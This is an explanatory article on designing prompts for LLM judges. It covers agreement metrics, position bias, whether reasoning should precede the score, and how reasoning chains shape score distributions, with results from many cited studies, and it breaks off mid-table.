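# Prompt design for LLM judges: asking for reasoning and evidence before the score

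## How an LLM judge produces a score, and how its reliability is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score a text, or compare two texts, against stated criteria. The text usually comes from another model. Developers use judges to rank chatbots and to pick the best of several drafts, mostly because human grading is slow and expensive. Common advice is to have the judge write its reasons before giving a score. To tell whether this works, we need to know how a model produces a score and what counts as a good one.

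### What the judge reads

Take a small case. A clinic posts this notice: "The clinic is closed from 24 to 26 December. The urgent line stays open." A model summarises it as: "The clinic and its urgent line are closed from 24 to 26 December." A judge has to rate the summary's faithfulness, meaning how well the source supports what the summary states. The prompt might read:

> Rate how faithful the summary is to the notice.
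>
> 5 = the notice supports every statement in the summary. 3 = the summary adds or distorts a minor detail. 1 = the summary contradicts the notice on an important point.
>
> Notice: [text]. Summary: [text].
>
> Reply with a single number from 1 to 5.

The first line is the task. The score descriptions form the rubric, the written criteria the judge must apply. The judged text and its source follow, and the output instruction comes last. It sets what the model writes and in what order. Some prompts also include a known good answer for comparison, called a reference answer. A careful human reader would give this summary a 1 or a 2, because someone who believed it would not call the urgent line.

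In pointwise judging, the model scores one answer at a time on a fixed scale. In pairwise judging, it sees two answers together and picks the better one, sometimes with a tie allowed. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off. Pairwise judging scales badly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems (6 systems make 15 pairs per question, 100 make 4,950). Pointwise judging needs only one judgment per answer, but it can miss small differences between two answers, and absolute scores are likely to drift when the judge model changes.

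### From tokens to a score

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a digit. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the whole prompt and whatever it has already written. The "2" that a judge returns is one token drawn from these probabilities. The probabilities of the possible scores form the judgment distribution. For the clinic summary, using invented numbers, it might be 0.30 for a 1, 0.40 for a 2, 0.15 for a 3, 0.10 for a 4 and 0.05 for a 5.

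The judge's probabilities for each score can be turned into a single score in several ways. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here a 2. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so about 15 runs in 100 would give this misleading summary a 4 or a 5. The temperature setting controls how far sampling strays from the most probable token, and temperature 0 amounts to greedy decoding. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, recommend computing the mean instead, here 2.2, which requires access to the probabilities as well as the text.

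An LLM judge's verdicts are often not repeatable even at temperature 0, which in principle should make them so. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that two judges from different model families changed verdicts between identical calls, with the model version fixed and the temperature at 0. The overall winner stayed the same across all ten re-runs, though the two systems being compared were of clearly different strength.

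With sampling on, a judge's verdicts can vary widely between runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight judges three times each with the same prompt. The most consistent, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of chatbot comparisons. On a test of factual errors in summaries, switching sampling off lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points. That is no more than one standard deviation between runs, so it is weak evidence for their conclusion that switching sampling off hurts accuracy. Taking the majority verdict of three sampled runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points over a single run.

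### Measuring agreement with people

Agreement is how closely a judge's scores or verdicts match those of humans. For pairwise verdicts, the simplest measure is accuracy, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the answer that people preferred. Wang and colleagues give one point for the right winner, half a point for a tie and nothing for the wrong winner. Pointwise scores can be evaluated the same way by treating the answer with the higher score as the winner, but they produce many ties. With greedy scores on a nine-point scale, GPT-4o tied on 17% of the pairs in RewardBench, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B tied on 35%.

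The best-known accuracy figure for LLM judges comes from Zheng and colleagues, who in 2023 compared GPT-4 with 58 human labellers, mostly graduate students, on answers to the 80 questions of MT-Bench. GPT-4 agreed with the humans on 85% of votes, and the humans agreed with one another on 81%. These figures, still quoted as proof that LLM judges match human graders, exclude ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. If both are counted as ties, GPT-4 still agrees with the humans about as often as they agree with one another, but the rates fall to 66% and 63%, where chance would give 33%.

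Chance is the general trouble with raw percentages. If 95% of items deserve the same label and two raters each use it 95% of the time without reading anything, they will agree on 90.5% of items, as Haldar and Hockenmaier point out. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement one would expect if the two raters labelled independently, each keeping to their own habits. Suppose a human and a judge sort 100 summaries:

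| | Judge: faithful | Judge: unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Human: faithful | 70 | 10 |
| Human: unfaithful | 10 | 10 |

The two raters agree on 80 of the 100 summaries, so $P_o = 0.80$. Each uses "faithful" 80% of the time, so by chance they would both choose it on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the summaries and both choose "unfaithful" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. $P_e$ is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. The 80% agreement also doesn't show that the judge missed half of the unfaithful summaries. If both raters had used each label half the time, the same agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60.

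A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Landis and Koch's widely used scale labels 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect", but they offered no evidence for these cut-offs. Kappa also depends on the mix of labels, so comparing it across datasets is risky. It is better to compare a judge's agreement with humans to the agreement among humans on the same items. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found a median kappa of 0.78 between LLM judges and experts across ten studies.

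Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike, which is wrong for a five-point scale. A judge that gives the clinic summary a 2 where the human gave a 1 has nearly got it right, and one that gives it a 5 has missed the error altogether. Quadratically weighted kappa charges each disagreement by the square of its distance:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

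$O_{ij}$ is the observed share of items that one rater scored $i$ and the other $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. A four-point miss counts sixteen times as much as a one-point miss. A judge can look much more reliable on one measure than on another. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge matched the experts' score exactly on 66.7% of items on a five-level scale, yet its weighted kappa was 0.84, because 98.5% of its scores were within one level of the experts'.

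Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement corrected for chance, and it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. It equals $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. The analyst chooses a distance that suits the scale to measure how far apart two ratings are. Social scientists commonly ask for an alpha of at least 0.8. On a subset of the MT-Bench votes, Haldar and Hockenmaier measured 82.7% accuracy among the human raters but an alpha of 0.478.

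Correlation is the other family of measures. Pearson's $r$ measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(x, y)}{s_x \, s_y}$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the human's and the judge's scores, and $s_x$ and $s_y$ are their standard deviations. The covariance in the numerator is the average, over all items, of the human score's difference from its mean times the judge score's difference from its mean.

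Kendall's tau uses only the ranking. It subtracts the number of item pairs that the judge and human rank in opposite orders from the number they rank in the same order, then divides by the total number of pairs. If a human scores four summaries 5, 4, 2 and 1 and the judge scores them 4, 5, 2 and 1, five of the six pairs match and one is reversed, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Short scales produce many ties, and a variant called tau-b adjusts for them.

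Pearson and Kendall correlations don't measure whether two raters give the same scores. If a human scores four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a harsh judge scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4, both correlations are 1 even though no scores match. Plain kappa is −0.23 and weighted kappa is 0.71. The right measure depends on the use, because this judge is fine for ranking systems but unsuitable for enforcing a rule such as "reject anything below 3". *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) applied both correlation and kappa to 54 judges grading answers against a reference. Thirty-six reached a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores, but only 27 of them also agreed with individual humans about as well as, or better than, the humans agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.801).

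Faithfulness is one of the easier things to judge, at least for news summaries. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that seven judges had Pearson correlations of 0.55 to 0.75 for factual accuracy and 0.40 to 0.54 for relevance on the SummEval benchmark.

### Consistent and wrong

Consistency is how often a judge repeats its verdict when it is given the same case again, either unchanged or presented differently. It is a separate property from quality, though it can be a tempting substitute because measuring it requires no human labels.

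A judge that gives everything a 4 repeats its own scores 100% of the time. If humans scored ten summaries, two at each level from 1 to 5, the judge would match them on two of the ten, or 20%. Its expected chance agreement is also 20%, so kappa is 0. Pearson's $r$ is undefined because the judge's scores never vary and the formula divides by zero. If its scores decide pairwise comparisons, every comparison is a tie and accuracy is 50%.

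Real judges can come close to this. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small, older models score 300 answers three times each on a scale of 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave the identical score all three times on 97.3% of answers, but its scores had a correlation of 0.275 with the average of nine human raters and were 23 points too high on average. Qwen2.5-7B repeated its scores slightly less often (92.3%) and had a slightly higher correlation with the human average (0.340). The human raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.967, so noisy labels can't explain the models' low correlations.

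Newer models have the same problem, though the evidence is less clear. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro graded legal reasoning about human rights cases. The models agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.41, well above the chance-corrected agreement among the three human annotators (0.09 to 0.14), but the best model's rank correlation with the human average was only 0.33. Because the annotators agreed so little on exact scores, some of that shortfall must come from inconsistency in the human scores.

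### Position bias and judging both orders

Position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, can make pairwise verdicts inconsistent. Zheng and colleagues tested for it in 2023 by swapping the order of two very similar answers, which is a hard test. GPT-4 kept its verdict on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%.

Order inconsistency is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the two responses swap positions. If ties are allowed, this share depends on whether a change between a win and a tie counts. Suppose that out of 100 pairs, a judge picks the same slot in both orders on 20 and calls a tie in only one order on another 10. Strict reversals are then 20% and total disagreement is 30%. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports the two separately,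 but many papers give a single number.

The standard remedy for position bias is to judge every pair in both orders and count the result as a tie unless the same answer wins both times. This doubles the number of judge calls. Assigning the order at random needs only one call per pair and balances the bias out over many pairs, but each single verdict is as biased as before. Judging both orders doesn't recover the right answer either, since a judge that always picks the first slot produces only ties. Pointwise judging avoids position bias because each answer is judged in its own prompt. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) used pointwise scoring.

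Better models still show position bias. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, where all the answers came from one model and were close in quality. Human annotators did no better, giving inconsistent verdicts on up to a third of pairs. When Zarei and colleagues made four judges choose between news summaries of equal length, between 24% and 53% of verdicts flipped.

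The size of the bias varies widely by model. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 order-sensitive summary pairs for Claude Haiku 4.5, which chose the second slot both times on 794 of them and the first slot both times on one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such pairs and favoured the second slot only slightly. The direction of the bias can also change for the same model. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second slot in that study but the first in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), where the first-shown answer won on 21 of 29 questions. The prompt's layout may partly explain this. In seven of Zarei and colleagues' eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the slot next to the source article, so moving the article could reverse the bias.

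Verdicts that flip are less likely to be correct. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compares four judges' verdicts with the reference labels of JudgeBench, a set of hard pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. On pairs where the verdict flipped, the judges' first verdict was right 47% to 51% of the time, which is about chance. On pairs where it held, they were right 60% to 69% of the time, so roughly a third of the stable verdicts were still wrong.

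## Writing the reasoning before the score

The clinic prompt asked for a bare number. This is direct scoring, in which the judge writes no reasoning at all. Developers usually want an explanation too, if only to find out why a summary got a 2, and the prompt then has to settle which comes first. A score-first prompt for the clinic summary might end like this:

> On the first line, write a single number from 1 to 5. On the next line, explain your score.

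A reasoning-first prompt asks for the same two things the other way round:

> Compare the summary with the notice and explain what you find. Then, on the last line, write a single number from 1 to 5.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample prompt for pointwise judging that puts a line for step-by-step analysis before the line for the score.

Many judges reply in JSON, a text format made of named fields, because a program can then pick out the score without guesswork. The order of the field names, or keys, decides which part the model writes first:

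```
Score-first:      {"score": 2, "reasons": "The urgent line stays open."}
Reasoning-first:  {"reasons": "The urgent line stays open.", "score": 2}
```

The order matters because the model writes the line from left to right. This difference is easy to overlook, since a program that looks up "score" gets a 2 from either line.

### The conditioning argument

The argument rests on the fact that each token depends on the text before it. Let $x$ be the prompt, $s$ the score, $r$ reasoning written before the score and $e$ an explanation written after it. The two prompts produce their replies in these steps:

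$$\text{score-first:}\quad s \sim p(s \mid x), \quad \text{then } e \sim p(e \mid x, s)$$

$$\text{reasoning-first:}\quad r \sim p(r \mid x), \quad \text{then } s \sim p(s \mid x, r)$$

The sign $\sim$ means "drawn from", and $p(s \mid x, r)$ is the probability of each score given the prompt and the reasoning. In the score-first case, the model draws $s$ without using $e$. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) makes the same point about prompts in general: if the conclusion has to come first, the model commits to it before generating the reasoning that should inform it.

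In the clinic case, a reasoning-first judge might write that the urgent line stays open in the notice but closes in the summary. With that contradiction already in the text, the next token is very likely to be a 1 or a 2. A score-first judge has to detect the contradiction while computing a single token. If it misses the contradiction and writes a 4, the explanation that follows is likely to defend the 4.

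Written reasoning can change the score, but not necessarily for the better. Suppose the judge writes that the dates are right and that the summary mentions the urgent line. Both remarks are true, and both make a 5 more likely, whether or not the summary deserves one. *AutoSec-RAN* (2026), which covers automated security analysis of mobile networks, has its judge write four sub-scores before a short rationale to stop the rationale from influencing the scores.

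Even when the score comes first, what the prompt asks for afterwards can change the score, because the output instruction is part of the prompt $x$.

The argument for writing the reasoning first assumes that the model generates text from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in many positions in parallel, so they may settle on an answer before finishing the reasoning that appears above it. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) tests such models with prompts that place the answer before or after the reasoning. Reasoning models are a more common complication, because they may work through the case in hidden text before writing the first visible field.

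### Evidence calibration

*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of the change in order. (This team is different from the one that studied the judgment distribution.) The test used the 80 questions of the Vicuna benchmark, each with one answer from ChatGPT and one from Vicuna-13B, a small open chatbot. Three of the paper's authors independently labelled each pair a win, tie or loss, and the majority label became the reference. The judges, GPT-4 and ChatGPT itself (a GPT-3.5 version), scored both answers from 1 to 10 in a single reply, and the answer with the higher score won.

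The reasoning-first prompt put the explanation before the score and changed little else. Wang and colleagues call this explanation "evaluation evidence" and the method evidence calibration, although the prompt doesn't ask for quotes from the answers. The table gives accuracy against the majority label, with kappa in brackets.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Score first | 52.7% (0.24) | 44.4% (0.06) |
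| Reasoning first | 56.5% (0.29) | 52.6% (0.23) |
| Reasoning first, mean of 3 samples | 58.7% (0.30) | 53.2% (0.24) |
| Reasoning first, mean of 6 samples | 60.9% (0.33) | 55.6% (0.27) |
| Reasoning first, 3 samples in each answer order | 62.5% (0.37) | 58.7% (0.31) |

The human annotators matched the majority label 71.7% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.54. Both figures are slightly inflated because each annotator's own label counted toward the majority.

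GPT-4 gained 3.8 points from the change of order alone, which is about three questions out of 80. Even if the new prompt corrected three verdicts and made none wrong, that is weak evidence, because three coin tosses all land the same way one time in four. ChatGPT gained 8.2 points, which is six or seven questions. If the new prompt corrected seven verdicts and made none wrong, a result that lopsided would occur by chance one time in 64. If it corrected 12 and made 5 wrong, the probability would be about one in seven. The published totals don't show how many verdicts changed in each direction.

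However, the change adds no cost because both prompts ask for an explanation. Wang and colleagues report $2.00 for each prompt with GPT-4 and $0.10 with ChatGPT. The gains in the lower rows of the table require extra samples. The last row uses six samples in all, so it is fairest to compare it with the row above. Judging both orders added 1.6 points over that row for GPT-4 and 3.1 for ChatGPT.

In the paper, ChatGPT with the score-first prompt changed its verdict on 82.5% of pairs when the answers swapped places. With three reasoning-first samples, it did so on 35.0%. But the score-first prompt was an unusually bad starting point. When the researchers had ChatGPT name the better answer instead of scoring both, using three reasoning-first samples only lowered the rate from 50.0% to 42.5%. Naming a winner also raised accuracy from 44.4% to 50.2% with the verdict still first, which is most of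 the improvement that came from putting the reasoning first.

### When the explanation comes after the score

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, compared four output instructions on GPT-3.5, keeping the task description and criteria fixed:

- Direct scoring demanded the score only.
- Free text ended with a question, such as how coherent the summary was, and left the form of the reply open.
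- Score then explanation asked for a rating followed by a rationale.
- Analysis then score asked for a concise analysis followed by a rating.

They averaged 20 sampled scores per text and compared the result with human ratings. On SummEval, which has 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles, the Pearson correlations were:

| Output | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
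| Direct scoring | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 |
| Free text | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 |
| Score then explanation | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 |
| Analysis then score | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 |

On Topical-Chat, a set of 360 chatbot replies, all three alternatives beat direct scoring on all four criteria. Across both datasets, direct scoring did better in only one comparison, against free text on relevance.

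The conditioning argument doesn't easily explain two of these rows. With the free-text prompt, GPT-3.5 mostly replied with a bare number, as it did in direct scoring, yet the correlation for coherence rose from 0.344 to 0.460. When the prompt asked for the score and then an explanation, the correlation rose to 0.557, although the model generated every score before its explanation. The improvement must have come from the wording of the prompt.

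Chiang and Lee suggest that a model that must explain its score afterwards tends to choose a score that is easy to explain, and that scores close to a human's are easier to explain. If this is right, asking for a score and then an explanation should work better than their free text prompt, which doesn't ask for an explanation. In a rough test using their results, it works better on coherence and relevance in SummEval, and on naturalness and groundedness (whether the reply uses a supplied fact) in Topical-Chat. Free text does as well or better on the other four criteria.

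Part of the free-text gain may come from the prompt's wording. The free-text prompt ended with a question that restated the criterion in plain words and repeated the scale, whereas the direct-scoring prompt ended with only the criterion's name. This difference can't explain the gain from asking for a score and then an explanation, because that prompt also ended with only the name. The hypothesis therefore remains plausible for some criteria but seems unnecessary for others.

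The SummEval results don't settle which order is better. Writing the analysis before the score does better on three criteria in the table and worse on relevance. When Chiang and Lee lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 and took five samples, giving the score before the explanation also did better on factual consistency, by 0.482 to 0.439.

The Topical-Chat results are harder to use because the paper appears to contain a copying error. It reports Pearson correlations calculated over the whole dataset and within each conversation. The analysis-then-score figures are identical to three decimals under both methods, while every other row changes. Analysis-then-score has the higher correlation on all four criteria with the whole-dataset figures, but on only two with the within-conversation figures. Chiang and Lee conclude that neither order is clearly better and advise always asking for an explanation,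 either before or after the score.

In *Exploring LLM Prompting Strategies for Joint Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation*, Stahl, Nehring and colleagues (2024) also found that a model scored school essays better when it had to explain each score after giving it.

### A change of order can move the whole scale

Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, isolated the order of JSON keys. Four GPT models from 2023 rated 25 sets of machine-written dialogues for problems such as repetition and contradiction. A 1 meant no issues and a 10 meant severe ones, so higher scores are harsher. These are the mean scores over ten trials:

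| JSON keys | gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | gpt-4-0613 | gpt-4-1106 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 4.03 | 6.18 | 3.13 | 6.74 |
| Score, then reasons | 4.66 | 6.76 | 3.26 | 7.69 |
| Reasons, then score | 5.78 | 7.99 | 5.34 | 7.54 |

Swapping the two keys made three of the four models harsher, by 2.08 points for gpt-4-0613. That model gave similar reasons in both orders. The fourth, gpt-4-1106, was already harsh and became slightly more lenient. A second version of the prompt, which showed a sample reply instead of describing the format, produced the same pattern.

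The prompt also contained special rules, including one to give the number of issues more weight than their impact. When Chen and colleagues removed the rules, most scores fell and the differences between formats shrank. A plausible explanation is that a rule about counting issues is easier to apply once the issues are written down.

These results show that a threshold doesn't carry over from one order to the other. Going by the averages, a team that flags any dialogue set scoring above 5 would start flagging typical sets after only swapping two keys in gpt-4-0613's output format. The study didn't compare the scores with human ratings, so it doesn't show that the harsher scores were better.

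The first two rows of the table also bear on Chiang and Lee's hypothesis. Asking for reasons after the score raised the mean score from gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, the version they used, by 0.63 points. For gpt-4-0613, the shift was only 0.13. An instruction to explain can therefore change a score before the model writes any explanation, as the hypothesis requires. This doesn't show that the change brings the score closer to what humans would give.

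### Order tests on newer models

The cleanest recent test is *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), which contains 114 pairs of circuit modules written in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. One module in each pair meets its specification and the other has a bug. Simulation confirms which is which, so the test doesn't rely on human preferences to determine the right verdict. The judge sees the specification and one module, and replies in JSON with a verdict, a confidence and a short reason.

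The default format puts the verdict first. The alternative puts the reason field before the verdict and tells the model to trace the circuit's signals and timing step by step. Together, these changes raised the accuracy of three models that normally give short answers by 11 to 16 percentage points. GPT-4.1, which had been rejecting more than half of the correct modules, went from 70% to 86%. Most of the improvement across the three models came from fewer false rejections.

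Mahmud then tested the two changes separately on the same three models. The table shows the average change in accuracy from the default, in percentage points. The bottom-right figure is the sum of the two separate effects and the reported interaction between them, about 7 points.

| | Verdict first | Reason first |
|---|---|---|
| No tracing instruction | 0 | +8 |
| Tracing instruction | −1 | about +14 |

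Moving the reason field before the verdict alone produced a statistically significant gain in all three models. Telling the model to trace the logic after its verdict tripled the length of the replies but produced no gain. This is what the conditioning argument predicts. It also counts against a strong form of Chiang and Lee's hypothesis, that a judge scores better the more it will have to explain, although even the default format asked for a short reason.

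In 15 of the verdict-first replies, the model gave a verdict, then worked through the logic and reached the opposite conclusion. Gemma 4, for example, called a module correct and then explained that it computed XOR where the specification required XNOR. When the reasoning came first, all 15 verdicts were correct. The new order made little difference for models that already reason at length before answering.

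*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse. Its judges decided whether answers to medical and scientific questions met individual rubric criteria, replying true or false. The researchers compared three formats: explanation then verdict, verdict then explanation, and verdict alone. Judges were most accurate when they gave the verdict before the explanation in five of eight settings.

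Zhang and colleagues also used the verdicts as rewards for training small models to answer such questions. Asking the judge for its verdict before its explanation produced the best-scoring model in 12 of 16 comparisons. Nearly all of this order's advantage over explanation first comes from the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B. Verdict first won all eight comparisons with that judge, while with GPT-OSS-20B it won four, tied two and lost two. They suggest that a weak judge writes inaccurate explanations, which then make its verdicts less accurate because each verdict is conditioned on the explanation before it.

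Several problems weaken the result. The correct labels came from a majority vote of three larger models, with no human involved, and one of those three also graded the trained models. Many of the gaps are also no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Still, the study includes a comparison that can test Chiang and Lee's hypothesis, because two of its formats put the verdict first and only one of them adds an explanation afterward. Training on the format with an explanation gave the better model in 12 of 16 comparisons, with one tie. This modestly supports the idea that asking for an explanation after the verdict helps, at least for small judges.

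The two 2026 studies also found effects in opposite directions, so a developer can't assume that reasoning will shift scores in a particular direction. Reasoning first made Mahmud's judges more lenient because they rejected correct code less often. It made the judges in Zhang and colleagues' study stricter, as they recognised fewer of the criteria that an answer met and more of those it didn't.

*FeedEval* (2026) reports that Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on essay scores and feedback, scored essays less well when trained to write the feedback first. Fine-tuning teaches a model to score directly from the essay, so a fine-tuned model may gain less from writing feedback first than a judge that is only prompted.

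Recent evidence on pairwise judging is thin. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) compares a simple judge with one that records judgments on separate components before its final preference. When the two responses swapped positions, the simple judge gave the same verdict on 76.7% of pairs for following instructions and 83.3% for creative quality, compared with 70.0% and 80.0% for the component-first judge. With only 30 pairs, the differences are two pairs and one pair. They don't show that the longer format hurts, but the results show no sign of the large drop in order inconsistency that Wang and colleagues saw with ChatGPT.

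### Formats that still put the score first

Some new benchmarks still ask for the score first. *FindLink* (Wei, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to give answers to questions about cancer research a single score from 0 to 5. The prompt asks for a JSON object with exactly two keys, "score and rationale", and limits the rationale to one sentence of at most 60 words. Because the prompt names the score first, a model will normally write the score before the rationale.

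The judge's average scores for 12 systems correlated at 0.958 with human averages on the same 24 questions. This is reassuring for ranking systems, but it doesn't show that the key order is harmless, since nobody tested the other order. Averages also hide errors on single answers, and even the judge's averages can differ substantially from human averages. Human reviewers gave Hunyuan-7B an average of 3.48 out of 5, while the judge gave it 2.25.

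A practical reason to put the score first is that a program can find it easily. A score at the end of a long reply is lost if the model hits its length limit, and a poorly written program may pick up another number from the reasoning instead. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, reports that asking for the rationale first made answers harder to extract. Fine-tuning the models on a fixed format largely removed the problem.

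Key order can also change by accident and distort a comparison of other prompt features. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10, and ratings led to the better model after training in 10 of 16 comparisons. But the published true-or-false template puts the explanation first, while the rating template puts the score first. Their experiment on explanations also includes true-or-false verdicts with the verdict first. Against those, ratings led to the better model in only 7 of 16 comparisons: seven of the eight with GPT-OSS-20B and none of the eight with Qwen2.5-3B.

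## How reasoning changes the distribution of scores

Before it scores the clinic summary, a reasoning-first judge could write any of a vast number of chains of thought. One might catch the contradiction about the urgent line, and another might check the dates and stop there. A single run shows one chain and the score that followed it. The overall probability of each score averages over every chain the judge could have written:

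$$p(s \mid x) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x)\, p(s \mid x, r)$$

The overall probability of a score is the average of its probabilities after each possible reasoning chain $r$, weighted by the probability of $r$. There are too many chains to compute this average exactly, but a developer can estimate it by sampling a few chains and averaging the score probabilities that follow them.

### What a single chain leaves out

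The law of total variance splits the spread of this distribution into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(s \mid x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_r\big[\operatorname{Var}(s \mid x, r)\big]}_{\text{within chains}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_r\big(\mathbb{E}[s \mid x, r]\big)}_{\text{between chains}}$$

The within-chain part is the uncertainty that remains in the score after the judge has written its reasoning. The between-chain part measures how much the mean score varies when the reasoning changes. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about images, uses the same split for answers that are either right or wrong.

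Suppose the judge catches the contradiction in 80% of its reasoning chains and misses it in the other 20%. If it catches the contradiction, the score that follows is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and if it misses, 4 or 5. The variance of the score after any one chain is therefore 0.25. The mean score is 1.5 when the judge catches the contradiction and 4.5 when it doesn't, so the variance between chains is 0.8 × 0.2 × 3² = 1.44. The total variance is 1.69, and 85% of it comes from differences between chains.

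A developer who runs this judge once and reads the token probabilities will see a variance of 0.25 whichever chain comes up. One time in five, all the probability will be on 4 and 5, and nothing in that run will show that most other chains lead to a 1 or a 2. A sample of five chains would include both high-scoring and low-scoring ones about two times in three.

In this example, sampling a second chain reduces variance more than using token probabilities does. Estimating the overall mean from one chain's token probabilities has a variance of 1.44, while averaging the sampled scores from two chains has a variance of 1.69/2, or about 0.85. If every chain led to the same mean, the token probabilities from a single chain would be enough.

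When a model scores directly, it computes the distribution of scores in one step, without writing a chain of reasoning. This distribution needn't match the one obtained by summing over reasoning chains, because the two prompts are different.

### The mean and the most likely score

Suppose a judge has these probabilities for two answers:

| | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Most likely score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
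| Answer A | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 4 | 4.45 |
| Answer B | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 4 | 3.55 |

Greedy decoding gives both answers a 4, a tie, although their mean scores differ by 0.9 points. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues formally that taking the most likely score maps many different distributions to the same number, and that the mean keeps more of the difference. The mean loses information too, since a certain 4 and an even split between 3 and 5 have the same mean.

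G-Eval, a judging method from 2023, computes its score by multiplying each possible score by the probability of its token and adding up the results. The G-Eval paper noted the benefits of this mean but didn't compare it with the most likely score, as Wang and colleagues point out in their 2025 study of the judgment distribution. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found that scores computed from the distribution usually beat decoded ones.

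Ties are most harmful when a judge has to pick the best of several candidate responses. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge used only about 20 distinct scores and tied 66.5% of candidate pairs, compared with 16.1% for the reference scores.

Now suppose the judge reasons first and concludes that each answer is good but flawed. If it then assigns 100% probability to a score of 4 for both, their mean scores become equal. If it assigns 99% to 4, with the remaining 1% on 5 for A and on 3 for B, the means are 4.01 and 3.99. The ranking is still correct, but a small change in the reasoning for either answer could reverse it.

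Sampling several chains of reasoning can recover a difference between two answers that received the same score, if other chains would have given different scores. Suppose 45% of the chains for answer A lead to a 5, 45% of those for answer B lead to a 3, and the rest lead to a 4. Averaging five chains per answer ranks A above B unless all ten give a 4, which happens about once in 400 tries. A majority vote is a poor substitute, because sampling more chains makes it more likely that both answers get a 4.

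### Four judges with and without reasoning

Wang and colleagues tested how reasoning interacts with using the mean of the score distribution. They used four non-reasoning models from 2024 as judges: GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, an open model trained for judging. The judges worked in three formats. In pointwise scoring, they scored answers from 1 to 9. In pairwise scoring, they gave each of two answers a score, and in pairwise ranking, they only chose the better answer.

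For the two pairwise formats, the researchers ran both answer orders and averaged the results. The reasoning version of each prompt asked for a brief explanation before the judgment, and the judge generated one chain of reasoning by greedy decoding. The test data were 2,985 RewardBench pairs, in four subsets, and the 1,132 MT-Bench pairs on which the human labellers were unanimous.

The mean beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. When Wang and colleagues used the mean, direct scoring beat reasoning in 30 of the 40 comparisons in the two scoring formats. These are the pointwise accuracies on RewardBench, in per cent:

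| Judge | Most likely score, with reasoning | Most likely score, direct | Mean, with reasoning | Mean, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
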